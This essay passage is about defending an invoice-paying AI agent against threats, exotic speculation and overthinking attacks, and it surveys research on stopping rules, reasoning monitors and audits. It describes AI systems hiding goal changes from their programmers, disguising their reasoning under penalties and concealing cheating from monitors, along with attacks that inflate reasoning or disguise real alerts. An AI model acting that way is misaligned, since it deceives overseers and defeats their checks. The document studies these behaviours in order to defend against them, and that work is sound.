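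The policy in the fourth row avoids this drawback. It deters the blackmailer because the threat doesn't affect whether the agent pays, and the agent can still read everything. But the blackmailer has to believe the agent will refuse even when $100 looks cheaper than $500. A designer can make that believable with software that blocks any payment without a matching purchase order, whatever the agent decides. The blackmailer would then have to find a person with the authority to override the block.

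The designer can also let genuine warnings affect the agent's actions without letting it read the threats. Ahmed and Salow argue that the sound principle behind Good's theorem is to make an action depend on the answer to a question, which doesn't always require learning the answer. In their example, a computer places a bet according to what a coin is made of, but the bettor never learns what the material is. Similarly, a separate program could hold every invoice whose account number has changed and discard the rest of the message.

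### Threats from minds the agent only imagines

Some writers on AI worry about threats that need no message, because the agent works out for itself what a distant mind would threaten. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, discusses superintelligences (AIs far more capable than people) that alien civilisations may have built. It proposes designing the first advanced AI so that it "just does not think about aliens, period". It gives four reasons:

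- The AI might simulate a hostile superintelligence so well that the simulated mind finds a way to influence the real world.
- It might conclude that it is probably in a simulation itself, and that whoever runs the simulation decides what is true of its surroundings.
- It might predict that a distant mind will do something terrible unless it changes its own goals and hides the change from its programmers.
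- Its model of an alien civilisation might contain minds that matter morally, so it could wrong them merely by running the model.

In the second and third cases, the AI does damage only if it acts on its conclusions. In the first and last, the harm starts inside the computation, so restricting the AI's actions might not prevent it.

Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* explains the second danger. Suppose an AI tries to do what its programmers want, and identifies them as whoever causes the keystrokes it receives. A distant superintelligence runs a million copies of this AI and gives them the same experiences. The AI can't tell whether it is one of the copies, so it puts its chance of being the original at about one in a million. It concludes that the superintelligence is probably causing its keystrokes, and starts doing what the superintelligence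 wants. The superintelligence never has to contact the original AI, which will act the same way if it merely expects such copies to exist.

According to Arbital, this should work by default under three conditions. The AI must reason about what causes its experiences. It must believe distant superintelligences are likely to use this kind of strategy and to care about what happens here. A change in its beliefs about its surroundings must also be able to redirect its goals. Designers have the most control over the last condition. If the invoice agent pays correct invoices whether or not it thinks its supplier is simulated, nobody can use its beliefs about simulation to control its payments.

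Arbital argues that the exclusion would barely limit what an AI can do, because no known task requires an AI to think about distant superintelligences unless the AI is meant to act with full autonomy. But the AI would have to avoid some natural questions, such as why astronomers haven't found signs of alien life. The proposal matters only for an AI that can model a dangerous mind or reason about this kind of influence between minds, and a language model doesn't simulate a hostile superintelligence by writing a paragraph about one.

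### Objections to excluding the topic

One commenter on Arbital's second entry calls exclusion "pretty futile", because a sophisticated AI will be able to imagine any scenario that people can. The commenter would rather limit the damage. If the AI makes only a few mistakes because it believes it is in a simulation, people can correct them, as long as a few mistakes can't cause a disaster. That condition is hard to meet, because every part of the system may make the same mistake at once and keep making it until someone intervenes.

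An AI that was 99.999% sure it was in a simulation could make tens of thousands of mistakes. The commenter considers this a failure of learning, because an AI that has wrongly predicted a hundred times that it is in a simulation should have noticed the pattern. A reply objects that the distant mind might really be running a million copies. The AI's belief would be well founded in that case, so a safeguard that removes only false beliefs wouldn't help. Learning from failed predictions also doesn't work against a simulator that intervenes only once, in the decision it cares about.

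A commenter on the first entry finds the concern unconvincing. The commenter argues that an AI with enough computing power to simulate a superintelligence will presumably also think about how to think, so the main task is to make sure it judges its own robustness accurately, which developers have to do anyway. The commenter adds that if safety researchers raise too many strange concerns, people will stop listening to the sound ones.

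One reply is that the danger is greatest for an AI whose designers have deliberately limited its goals. Such an AI might have great computing power but use only a fraction of it, while a hostile mind simulated inside it would be smaller but have no such limits. This is a reasonable point about a hypothetical design, but it doesn't show how to build the exclusion.

Building an AI that doesn't think about a particular subject may be very hard, because facts are connected. *Epistemic exclusion* asks how to build an AI that predicts everything well except the contents of a particular basement, which it must neither know nor want to know. The AI would probably develop something that isn't technically a model of the basement but does the same job, because this would improve its other predictions. Likewise, an invoice agent forbidden to think about criminals might develop a category of "suppliers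 whose payments go wrong". It would still be reasoning about fraud, but in terms harder for people to check.

An exclusion may also not last. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* argues that a capable AI might eventually find that it has to remove the exclusion to do its job. It would then meet the dangerous ideas with only the defences it had designed for itself. The essay favours giving the AI good defences from the start, but acknowledges that it has no method for doing so.

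### Racing to commit

Fear of learning something harmful can also make an agent act too early. In *The Commitment Races problem*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences. They give in to credible threats and make threats when they expect the victim to give in. Each therefore wants to commit before it learns of the other's commitment. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, but they crash if both do it at the same moment.

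Suppose two agents are dividing $100. Each can adapt to the other's demand or commit in advance to taking $90. The table gives the payoff to one of them.

| | The other adapts | The other has committed to $90 |
|---|---|---|
| Adapt | $50 | $10 |
| Commit to $90 | $90 | $0 |

If p is the chance that the other agent will adapt, committing earns 90p and adapting earns 50p + 10(1 − p), so committing is better whenever p is above 20%. If two agents each believe p is above 20%, both will commit and get nothing. Each would also hesitate to think further, because it might learn that the other had already committed and that it now had to settle for $10.

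Agents with good intentions can end up in the same position. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies but define bullying by different mathematical standards of fairness. Suppose again that there is $100 to divide, but that the second AI can use at most $50. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two gains, which gives each AI $50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, which is $66.67 for the first and $33.33 for the second. If each AI insists on the standard that favours it, their demands add up to $116.67. Each then regards the other as a bully and is committed to punishing it.

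One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this and make better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that they have an incentive to commit before they have learned enough to choose well. Another objection is that people seldom make or carry out such threats. He answers that an AI could make itself keep a threat by altering its own code, and might worry less than people do about retaliation or its reputation. He isn't certain the problem is big. The strongest evidence against it may be that an AI persuaded by "commit now, before the others do" would probably fall for many other urgent arguments too, and so be too foolish to do much harm. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but wouldn't rely on it.

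*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that an agent can think for as long as it likes, provided it commits before simulating the other side. The essay adds that the agent should commit to punishing excessive demands in proportion to their excess. In its example, two agents each demand 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, so they waste 6% of the pie but avoid a war.

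Within days, the author had found problems with the argument. An agent may be unable to think clearly about its own commitment without accidentally imagining the other side fairly accurately. It might also gain by making an exception for opponents that committed without knowing it would yield to them, which would again reward early commitment. The author still thought that proportional punishment might keep small disagreements from escalating.

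### Learning and bargaining position

An agent in such a race has to trade what it can learn against its bargaining position. If it adapts to what it learns, it can avoid a crash, but others can exploit its willingness to adapt. It can prevent this by fixing its behaviour in advance, but then it has to choose while it knows little. Even working out what the other side is likely to do counts as learning.

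Some theorists propose making agents "updateless", meaning that they follow the policy that looked best before they received any information instead of deciding afresh as they learn more. An updateless agent can read a threat and still refuse to give in, because being known to refuse was the better policy in advance. It therefore doesn't need to avoid information, as long as it chooses which information may change its actions.

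In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto (2024) responds to the hope that superintelligent AIs will avoid conflict because they will be updateless. An updateless agent's policy can be no better than the beliefs it started with. If it began by assuming that others would yield, it might commit to an aggressive policy and keep to it even after meeting an agent that won't yield. Two updateless agents with different starting beliefs can also adopt conflicting policies.

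Companies know a great deal about invoices and extortion, so the starting beliefs about ordinary blackmail are good enough for a designer to safely fix a policy of never paying because of a threat. Nobody knows nearly as much about how distant superintelligences behave, so a permanent commitment about them is much more likely to be a mistake.

### Excluding, postponing or limiting action

A designer who worries about a topic like this has at least two alternatives to excluding it. The designer can have the agent record the question for later, or let the agent think about it but prevent it from taking irreversible actions based on its conclusions.

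| Approach | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude the topic | Could prevent harm that starts inside the computation | Hard to build, and may hide real dangers |
| Postpone it | Avoids commitments made in ignorance | Someone has to take it up later, with sound standards |
| Allow thought but bar irreversible action | Keeps real warnings in view | Doesn't prevent harm inside the computation |

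An agent can postpone questions that don't need an immediate answer. If it starts to wonder what a distant superintelligence wants while processing invoices, it can write a one-line note and go back to work, because no payment depends on the answer. Waiting may be better even in a commitment race, where it lets others commit first. The argument for committing early rests on speculative claims about minds the agent has never encountered, and making a permanent commitment on such weak grounds could be much worse than losing some bargaining power. Fraudsters also often demand that people act before they have time to think.

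Leaving the question for later usually means leaving it to a more capable AI. This works well for questions that evidence can settle, such as whether an account number is correct. It is less reliable for questions such as what counts as a fair demand, how to treat very unlikely possibilities, or which decisions would be catastrophic mistakes. An AI can do well on every task that people can check and still have poor standards for answering these questions, and it may pass those standards on to its successors.

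For example, an AI might promise to do whatever a wiser version of itself would choose, and define "wiser" as having more evidence but the same method of reasoning. If it later finds that the method was flawed, the promise still binds it to that method. People therefore have to get some attitudes right before they delegate the reasoning to AIs, including when an AI may revise its earlier commitments, but they don't have to settle what a distant superintelligence wants.

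The most practical approach for an agent that handles payments is to require approval for irreversible actions. The agent can read a threat, look for signs of fraud and report what it finds, but it needs approval to pay, delete records or make binding promises. Arbital similarly suggests avoiding designs in which the AI's beliefs about its surroundings are enough to cause a catastrophe. People should have a direct signal, such as a switch, that works whatever the AI believes about who is pressing it.

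This approach has two gaps. Someone who profits from delay can send alarming messages to make the agent hold payments, at $300 each. The agent might also persuade the person who gives approval, in which case the threat still succeeds. The software should therefore let a payment through if it passes the ordinary checks, and the approver should see the evidence as well as the agent's argument.

Harm that starts inside the computation needs a separate safeguard. A designer could forbid the agent to run detailed simulations of other minds while still letting it discuss them. This would be easier to enforce than a ban on the topic, because simulating a superintelligence would presumably take an enormous amount of computation, and an invoice agent would reach an ordinary computing limit long before it made any real progress.

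## Training a model to stop

A computing limit outside the model stops an agent whether it is halfway through a useful check or reasoning about an imagined disaster. Developers can also train a model, or a smaller program that supervises it, to choose a better stopping point. Researchers developed these methods mostly to save tokens on mathematics, science and programming problems, so it is unclear whether they help with speculative hypotheses.

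### Paying for reasoning that helps

De Sabbata and colleagues made an early attempt in 2024 to build the value of computation into a language model's training. If x is a question, y its correct answer and z a chain of reasoning, their reward for z is

log π(y | z, x) − log π(y | x) − γ × l(z)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives the correct answer without reasoning, and π(y | z, x) is the probability after the reasoning z. The reasoning contains l(z) tokens, and γ is the penalty for each one. If reasoning raises the chance of a correct answer from 20% to 80%, the benefit is log 4, or about 1.4, before subtracting the penalty. If it leaves the chance unchanged, the benefit is zero and only the penalty remains.

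During training, the model wrote four chains of reasoning for each question. The researchers discarded those with below-average rewards, trained the model to imitate the rest, and repeated this five times. They compared the result with STaR, a similar method that keeps any reasoning that leads to a correct answer. With the new reward, the small model Llama-3.2-3B used 171 tokens per answer instead of 223 and scored slightly higher on accuracy (50.1 against 47.4).

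The model also learned to use more tokens on harder questions. It used 145 tokens on questions that the original model got wrong without reasoning and 72 on those it got right. The developer's standard instruction-tuned version of the same model used about 220 on both. De Sabbata and colleagues did not test the method on agents, but said that the reward for agents would also have to penalize tool use.

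### Predicting what more thought would achieve

More recent methods often leave the reasoning model unchanged and train a small program to decide when it should stop. Ni, Abulkhanov and colleagues (2026), in *Same Beliefs, Different Policies*, describe one called BELT, which reads the model's internal activity as it reasons. At regular intervals, it estimates the probability that:

- the model would be correct if it answered now;
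- it would be correct if it reasoned to the end;
- it would have a correct answer at some later point, even if it then changed its mind;
- its present answer is the one it would eventually give.

To get training data, the researchers took the model's reasoning on thousands of maths problems, made it answer at many points along the way, and marked the answers. They then fitted a simple stopping rule to maximise

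correctness − λ × tokens used

where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If the token price λ is 0.00002, another 5,000 tokens cost 0.1. They are worth using only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. A developer who wants a different price has to refit only the stopping rule, because the four predictions don't depend on the price.

On five sets of maths problems from outside its training sources, BELT cut token use by 41% with one small model and 51% with another, without reducing accuracy. Ni and colleagues also trained the same program directly on the score adjusted for token use, without the four predictions, and it ended up either always stopping or never stopping. A program that always stops learns almost nothing about the reasoning it has cut off, so training can't correct it. A designer who simply rewards an agent for dropping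 strange worries could likewise end up with an agent that always drops them.

### Counting the later benefits

Reasoning at one step may help an agent only several steps later. For example, a little thought before changing a calendar entry can prevent a series of repairs. *PORA* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures this benefit by running the rest of a task twice from the same point. The agent gets a short reasoning allowance for its next step in one run and a long one in the other, and both runs then follow the same policy to the end. The differences in the final result and in total computation are used to train a small controller.

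In use, the controller predicts the benefit of the long allowance instead of running both versions. It then subtracts a penalty for using budget that later steps may need, and chooses the long allowance if the result is zero or more.

On one memory test, the short allowance was 128 tokens and the long one was 1,024. The agent succeeded on 81.3% of questions with the controller, 71.0% with the short allowance every time, and 74.8% with the long one every time. On another memory test, always using the long allowance was better than using the controller, at 83.9% against 81.3%. On 126 programming problems, the agent solved 93 with the controller and 92 with the long allowance every time, but it used about half as many tokens with the controller. When the researchers shuffled the training data so that the measured benefits no longer matched the situations they came from, the agent solved only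 83.

An invoice company could use this method for ordinary fraud by replaying past invoices twice, once with more thought and once with less. At a fraud rate of 2%, about 49 in 50 pairs would involve a genuine invoice, so the company would need many pairs to learn much.

### A separate controller

*MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the controller. It reads another model's reasoning at the ends of paragraphs and can let it continue or instruct it to be briefer, skip unnecessary steps, or conclude. In training, a correct answer scores 1, plus a bonus of up to 0.5 if it is shorter than other correct answers to the same question. A wrong answer scores −1 whatever its length, so the controller gains nothing by giving up early.

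With the model used in training, the controller raised average accuracy by 4.7 percentage points and cut response length by 53.3%. It also worked on models not used in training, such as Qwen3-14B, where it raised accuracy by 2.9 points and cut length by 50.3%.

When the researchers doubled the bonus, accuracy on a set of competition maths problems fell from 56.7% to 30.7%, below the 50.0% that the model achieved with no controller. They also tested several larger models as controllers without special training. One of them, GPT-5.6-Luna, cut the length of reasoning on another set of maths problems by 75.7%, but accuracy fell from 73.5% to 53.0%. A capable model can therefore be poor at judging which thoughts to cut. Training mostly taught the small controller to interfere less. On the hardest problems in one test, it let the reasoning continue at 0.6% of decision points before training and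 77.2% afterwards.

The controller in the Meta-Reasoning Agent of Dahal and colleagues follows instructions instead of being trained. It repeatedly assesses the work so far, proposes what to do next, evaluates the proposals against the remaining budget, and assigns the chosen work. The proposal stage doesn't receive the remaining budget as input, so that it can suggest valuable work that would use much of it.

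If a proof depends on one doubtful step, the controller can have that step checked, start a new proof or submit the one it has. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on difficult proofs, the controller ranked a correct proof above an incorrect one 88% of the time, compared with 55% for the confidence ratings of the workers that wrote the proofs. But on chess problems, the agent did worse than a simpler one, apparently because extra checking disrupted answers that were already correct.

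Its instructions for reasoning tasks tell it to continue by default and to recommend stopping only if it is confident enough in an answer to risk the whole run on it. That makes sense for a proof, but no one could be that sure about the invoice agent's speculative worry, so an agent with these instructions might keep investigating until the budget ran out.

### Questions without an answer key

The researchers scored all these methods on tasks with checkable results, such as a correct number or a program that passes its tests. The exotic worry has no such result, but De Sabbata and colleagues' formula needs a correct answer y, and BELT needs someone to mark the model's answers. Paired runs don't solve the problem either. If paying an invoice had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster, a designer would need about a billion pairs to expect to see one. A simulation could produce disasters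 more often, but only those the designer had thought of and programmed.

A designer can supply the answer by hand, for instance by marking "pay" as correct whenever the model has a speculative worry about an invoice. The model would then learn to reach the designer's answer with fewer tokens, but training would provide no evidence that the answer was right.

A habit learned on checkable tasks might still carry over. BELT learned only from mathematics, but it also saved tokens on programming problems and in two text games. In one game, it removed 85% of the agent's thinking without lowering its score. In the other, where thinking raised the success rate from 4.5% to 33.6%, the best version could remove only about 20%, and that figure was very uncertain. De Sabbata and colleagues' models also used fewer tokens than STaR on a broad knowledge test they weren't trained on. But all these tasks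 have answers, and these papers do not test whether the trained systems spend less thought on a hypothesis that nobody can check. Ni and colleagues also note that they haven't evaluated BELT for safety-critical decisions.

It is hard to predict how either method would handle an unanswerable question. BELT was trained only on questions that had answers, so its estimates might be inaccurate for one that doesn't. If they were accurate, reasoning to the end would appear no more likely to give a correct answer than stopping now, and BELT would stop. Wen and colleagues' controller may wrongly let the model continue if it treats an unanswerable question like a very hard one. It allowed reasoning to continue at 65.8% of decision points on the easiest problems and 77.2% on the hardest.

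An agent that learned only to be brief might also drop useful checks and keep the speculation. Speculation can grow even when the reasoning gets no longer, as o3's metagaming showed.

### Why penalising the thoughts can backfire

A designer who can't grade the answer might grade the reasoning instead, for example by deducting points whenever the model writes about being in a simulation. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar penalty on three simple tasks. Models were rewarded for correct answers but penalised for using certain words in their reasoning that they would normally need to solve the task. They learned to use substitutes and kept solving the tasks in the same way.

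In one task, the model had to track a coin through a series of flips, and it was correct 98% of the time while using substitute symbols. When the researchers inserted a fixed symbol at the start of its reasoning, accuracy fell to about 55%, close to chance, so the model was relying on the disguised reasoning for its answer. In a task involving people's names, it also learned to disguise names that the researchers had never penalised. A more capable monitor might have recognised the substitutes, but the penalty came from a simple word filter, and a designer who penalises the word "simulation" is using much the same method.

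In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) studied a model that had learned to hide cheating. They trained it to write programs that passed the tests it could see while avoiding detection by a monitor that read its reasoning. They then selected a version that often failed hidden tests and concealed this in its reasoning. The monitor caught only 1.4% of its cheating programs. The result shows that monitoring can fail badly, but it does not show how often this happens, because the researchers deliberately produced and selected the behaviour.

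Training the model to write reasoning that gave more information about its eventual output partly undid the damage. This training used no feedback from a monitor, so it gave the model no particular monitor to evade. Afterwards, the monitor caught 37.4% of the cheating programs and wrongly flagged 3.9% of the others. Rewarding longer reasoning instead raised the detection rate to only 3.9%. With either method, most of the cheating still escaped detection, so it is better to avoid teaching concealment in the first place.

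### What outcome-based rewards leave unsolved

An outcome-based reward depends on what the agent does, such as whether it holds a fraudulent invoice and pays a genuine one. It gives the model no direct reason to hide its thoughts, because the model can openly consider whether it is in a simulation and still get full marks for handling the invoice correctly.

But the reward also gives the model no reason to keep its reasoning informative. Anwar and colleagues explain that training shapes reasoning to help produce a high-scoring output, and that a reader may need information that doesn't raise the score. If the invoice agent holds a payment because it suspects a test but writes that the account number looks odd, it earns the same reward as it would for giving its real reason. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) states the general problem in its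 title. A model may also learn to please whatever judges the outcome, especially if the judge is another model reading its report.

A per-token penalty puts some pressure on the reasoning even if the designer never penalises a topic. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three models with three methods of encouraging short reasoning. A monitor could usually still detect when a user's opinions had influenced an answer, even when the reasoning was up to 70% shorter.

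The heaviest shortening did more harm. In one test, the researchers added a misleading hint to medical questions, such as a remark that most colleagues preferred a certain wrong answer. When one model gave the hinted answer, the monitor judged that its reasoning had ignored the hint in 6% of cases before training and 40% after the heaviest shortening.

Short reasoning also made some models less consistent. When predicting diabetes from patient records, one model gave its most common answer to the same question 99.4% of the time before training and 83.5% afterwards. An invoice agent with this problem might pay one invoice and hold an identical one, giving equally sensible-sounding written reasons for both decisions.

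A moderate penalty on all tokens therefore seems safer than a large one or a penalty on particular subjects. Some of the lost information can also be recovered. Anwar and colleagues trained a larger model to be brief, which lowered its reasoning's average rating for completeness and clarity from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Their repair method recovered 56.3% of that loss while keeping 80.2% of the token savings.

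### What to teach instead

The simplest approach is to train in a ban on certain topics, so that the agent never considers simulations, distant minds or improbable catastrophes. The designer would need many examples in which a prompt raises one of these topics and the agent carries on with its task, and others in which the topic is legitimate, as when a supplier sells flight simulators. The agent might learn that it can ignore whatever accompanies certain words. A criminal could then get less scrutiny for a new account number by mentioning a simulation in the same message. If the designer enforces the ban by penalising the agent's reasoning, the agent may also learn to disguise its thoughts.

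A less drastic option is to set a budget for each topic. The agent might get 2,000 tokens to consider fraud and 200 to consider an exotic disaster. The training examples would have to include cases where 200 tokens are enough to find a real problem, and others where the agent runs out and has to act without an answer. The agent could learn to describe an exotic worry as fraud to get the larger budget. It could also learn to treat the budget as a quota. One method that Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested penalises a model for using fewer or more tokens than its target, which would teach an agent to use all 200 tokens every time.

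The designer could instead train the agent to follow the evidence rule described earlier, under which an unsupported danger can't affect the decision. This requires pairs of examples in which the same claim appears with and without evidence. The main risk is that the agent will learn to judge evidence by its appearance. For instance, it might trust an official-looking log that the sender wrote and attached. If the training examples rarely contain real evidence, the agent may stop looking for it. The rule also can't help with a danger that produces no evidence in advance.

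Finally, a designer could teach the agent to note the hypothesis in one line, take the safe default and report it. The training examples should cover many kinds of strange claim, including unfamiliar ones. They should also include ordinary invoices that the agent should pay without comment. If training penalises bad payments but not late fees, the agent will learn to hold every payment.

The one-line note could also become an empty formality. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes an attempt to make a model's stated reasoning more faithful by rewarding the model when its behaviour depended on that reasoning. Faithfulness did not measurably improve, probably because the model could earn the reward by depending on the presence of some reasoning, whatever its content. An agent rewarded just for writing a note might likewise write the same sentence every time. The designer should therefore check that the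 note names the claim and records what the agent looked at.

Combining the evidence rule with the note and report is probably best. The agent then pays or holds the invoice based on the evidence, and people can read in the note what it set aside. If the agent can't do the check, it should hold the invoice. Software can enforce a single token limit for the whole decision, so the agent gets no extra tokens by relabelling a worry.

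### One training pair

Suppose the agent has a $10,000 invoice from a company that maintains pumps at a chemical plant. The purchase order and account number are correct, and the agent can search the plant's records once before deciding. The two examples differ in what the search finds.

| | Without evidence | With evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Message in the inbox | "If you pay this invoice, valve 6 will open and flood the plant." | "If you pay this invoice, valve 6 will open and flood the plant." |
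| Result of the search | The payment system has no connection to the valves. Valve 6 did not move within an hour of any of the last 12 payments. | A contractor connected valve 6 to payment confirmations last month. It opened 40 seconds after the latest payment, and an operator closed it by hand. |
| Reasoning to reward | The message says that paying will open valve 6. The plant's records show no connection and no earlier case. The claim doesn't affect this payment. | The message says that paying will open valve 6. The plant's records show a connection and one earlier case. I should hold the payment. |
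| Action to reward | Pay the invoice. | Hold the invoice. |
| Report to reward | A line in the daily log: "Message claimed payment would open valve 6. Plant records show no link. Paid." | An immediate alert to the duty engineer: "Payment may open valve 6. It opened after the last payment. Invoice on hold; records attached." |

At the start of training, the designer can have the model imitate the reasoning in the table. Later, the designer should base rewards on the search, the action and the accuracy of the report, and should not penalize strange remarks in the reasoning.

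A program can score all three of these without an estimate of how often strange warnings are true, but a high score shows only that the agent followed the rule. The designer still has to decide whether the rule is good.

A single pair could teach the agent a trivial rule, such as holding an invoice whenever the search result mentions a contractor. Other pairs should therefore include a contractor who only repainted the valve, a valve that opened on a day with no payments, and a forged record attached to the message. The set should also include ordinary and strange claims with equally strong evidence, so that the agent doesn't judge a claim by how strange it sounds.

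The proportion of true claims in training also matters. If only one claim in 1,000 were true, an agent that ignored them all would choose the right action 99.9% of the time. With equal numbers of true and false claims, ignoring them all would be right only half the time, but the agent may then expect half of all strange messages to be true. That does little harm when the search shows whether a claim is true. For cases where it doesn't, the designer should include training examples in which the records are unavailable, and reward the agent for holding the invoice and telling a person why.

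## Testing the limit for blind spots

An agent can score perfectly on training pairs like these and still have a blind spot, because the same designer wrote the rule and the examples. Everyday use is unlikely to expose the blind spot, so the designer has to search for it. A sensible first step is to consider who would benefit from it.

### Who could exploit what

Anyone whose text reaches the agent can try to influence how much it thinks. For the invoice agent, this includes suppliers, strangers who know its email address and the owner of any web page it reads.

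| Attacker's aim | Method | Likely cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Waste computation | Plant text that sets off long reasoning | Tokens, plus $300 if the payment is late |
| Hide a fraud | Make signs of the fraud look absurd or routine | $10,000 |
| Crowd out a check | Use up the agent's budget before it compares account numbers | $10,000 |
| Bury a warning | Send so many strange claims that nobody reads the agent's reports | $10,000 |

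The main danger for an agent with no limit on deliberation is wasted computation. If there is a limit, someone can exploit it, or the reports that accompany it, to hide a fraud, crowd out a check or bury a warning.

Two research groups have measured how much computation an overthinking attack can waste. In *OVERTHINK*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) tampered with documents and code that models consulted during a task. In *CODE*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) planted one misleading document in a collection that models searched for facts. The table gives some of their results.

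| Study | Model and task | Reasoning tokens, normal → attacked | Accuracy, normal → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | o1, questions about short passages | 160 → 7,440 | 100% → 100% |
| Kumar and colleagues | o1, general-knowledge questions | 570 → 7,150 | 91% → 95% |
| Kumar and colleagues | OpenCode, programming | 722 → 9,175 | 100% → 100% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen-Plus, multi-step questions | 2,252 → 55,665 | 54% → 78% |
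| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.1, harder multi-step questions | 970 → 5,164 | 51% → 70% |

Kumar and colleagues measured increases in token use of up to 46, 13 and 12 times on their three sets of questions. Zhang and colleagues measured increases of 5.3 to 24.7 times across five commercial models. Newer models were no more resistant. Under attack, Claude 3.7 used about 1,700 reasoning tokens per question, and Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, used about 3,900. Because the answers stay correct, a test that marks only answers will miss the attack, so an audit has to count tokens too.

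At the $10 per million tokens assumed earlier, even 55,665 tokens cost only 56 cents. Delay will probably cost the invoice company more. If its software holds every invoice the agent hasn't finished by the deadline, an attacker who slows the agent down enough can cost the company $300 each time.

The obvious defences helped only partly. Kumar and colleagues tried three programs that screen inputs for malicious instructions, and none flagged the attack. Having another model filter the documents also removed useful information, roughly halving accuracy in one version of the attack and reducing it to zero in another. Zhang and colleagues told models to be brief, which cut GPT-5.1's increase from 7.6 times to between 2.1 and 3.9 times, and DeepSeek-R1's from 20.8 times to between 8.5 and 14.6 times. Asking for brevity therefore can't replace a limit enforced by software. Kumar and colleagues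 also suggest basing the amount of reasoning on the user's question, which an attacker can't edit, but they didn't test this.

Attackers can also do the opposite and make models skip reasoning they need. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites inputs that do this and concludes that current models resist neither kind of manipulation well.

### Alarms in disguise

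The nearest evidence on how attackers exploit an agent's readiness to dismiss things comes from computer security. Monitoring software raises far more alerts than staff can read, and a language model can close the harmless ones. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested this in a simulation of a large technology company. The models closed about 90% of the false alarms they saw. They also closed every alert for 31–44% of the real attacks that earlier stages had detected, so no person would have heard of those attacks.

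Canale then had another model play an attacker who could edit a few text fields, see whether the alert closed, and try again. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite closed the alerts for 19 of 46 attacks without any disguise. Plausible cover stories got it to close 22% of the remaining alerts on the first attempt and 56% within eight. Gemini 4 closed 4 of 28 without a disguise, and cover stories worked on 17% of the rest. Instructions telling the model to ignore the alert hardly ever worked. An audit that allowed one attempt per attack would have measured well under half of Flash-Lite's real weakness, so the audit should also let its attacker retry.

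These cover stories made attacks look routine rather than absurd, so the results don't measure how often an agent would dismiss a real danger because it sounded ridiculous. But if an agent has a limit on far-fetched claims, criminals could also try to hide an attack by making it look absurd. The designer has to test both methods.

### Cases that differ in one fact

*Don't Start What You Can't Finish* has a useful method for building such tests. Its audit, SSTA-32, has eight families of four tasks, and small edits within a family change the right response. In one family, the agent sees a table of gross and net revenue for three quarters. If the user asks for net revenue in the second quarter, the agent can answer. If the user leaves out the word "net", the agent should ask which figure they want. If the user wants a change to a spreadsheet that the agent can't open, it should request access.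 If the user asks about the fourth quarter, which the table doesn't cover, it should decline.

*Don't Start What You Can't Finish* also sets rules for writing the tasks before any model sees them. Each unanswerable task has exactly one obstacle. A reviewer then checks whether a reasonable person could defend a different response, and if so, the author rewrites the task.

With ordinary instructions, the model attempted 41.7% of the tasks that it should have queried or declined. When it also had to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, it attempted none of them, but it chose the right alternative only 58.3% of the time because it often declined when it should have asked for something. Giving it the list of four possible responses raised the share of right choices to 91.7%. A confidence rating can show that something is wrong without showing what to do about it, so an audit should make the agent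 choose between named actions. These figures are weak evidence because the audit covered only 32 tasks and one model, which answered in a session that also contained the correct labels.

A family for the invoice agent could start with a message saying that someone has replaced the supplier's account number. An exotic version is identical except that it blames "someone outside our simulated world." The designer combines each wording with three results from the company's records.

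| What the records show | Right action with either wording |
|---|---|
| The number matches the last 12 payments | Pay |
| An unknown user changed the number yesterday | Hold |
| The archive doesn't respond | Hold and tell a person |

If the number has changed and the agent holds the invoice after the ordinary message but pays it after the exotic one, the agent has a blind spot. If the number matches and the agent spends far more tokens on the exotic message, it is wasting effort. If the number matches but the agent holds the invoice because the ordinary message sounds believable, it is judging by tone instead of evidence.

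The test includes the case with the broken archive because agents often treat a failed search as evidence that nothing is wrong. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common ways of organising an agent on 1,247 security alerts, 225 of them from attacks. The agents all used the older model GPT-4.1 and had to search for their own evidence. Each of the five missed at least 40.4% of the attacks. When the searches found no records, four of the five dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts.

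Across all five, agents dismissed 1,148 alerts after finding nothing, and 211 of these (18%) were attacks. Attacks also made up 18% of the whole set, so the agents would have done no worse by dismissing alerts at random. A rule that only evidence can affect a decision makes this mistake more likely unless the agent distinguishes a search that ruled something out from one that didn't work.

The designer should also ask other people to write some of the families and keep those out of training. Canale's complete system detected 88% of attacks of the types its designer had used to tune it, but only 17% of attacks of the types held back.

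### Scoring missed alarms and wasted effort

An accuracy figure alone doesn't show which kinds of errors an agent makes. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested models on 100 security alerts, half of them real attacks. GPT-5 scored 98%, missing two attacks and raising no false alarms. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 96%, missing no attacks but raising four false alarms.

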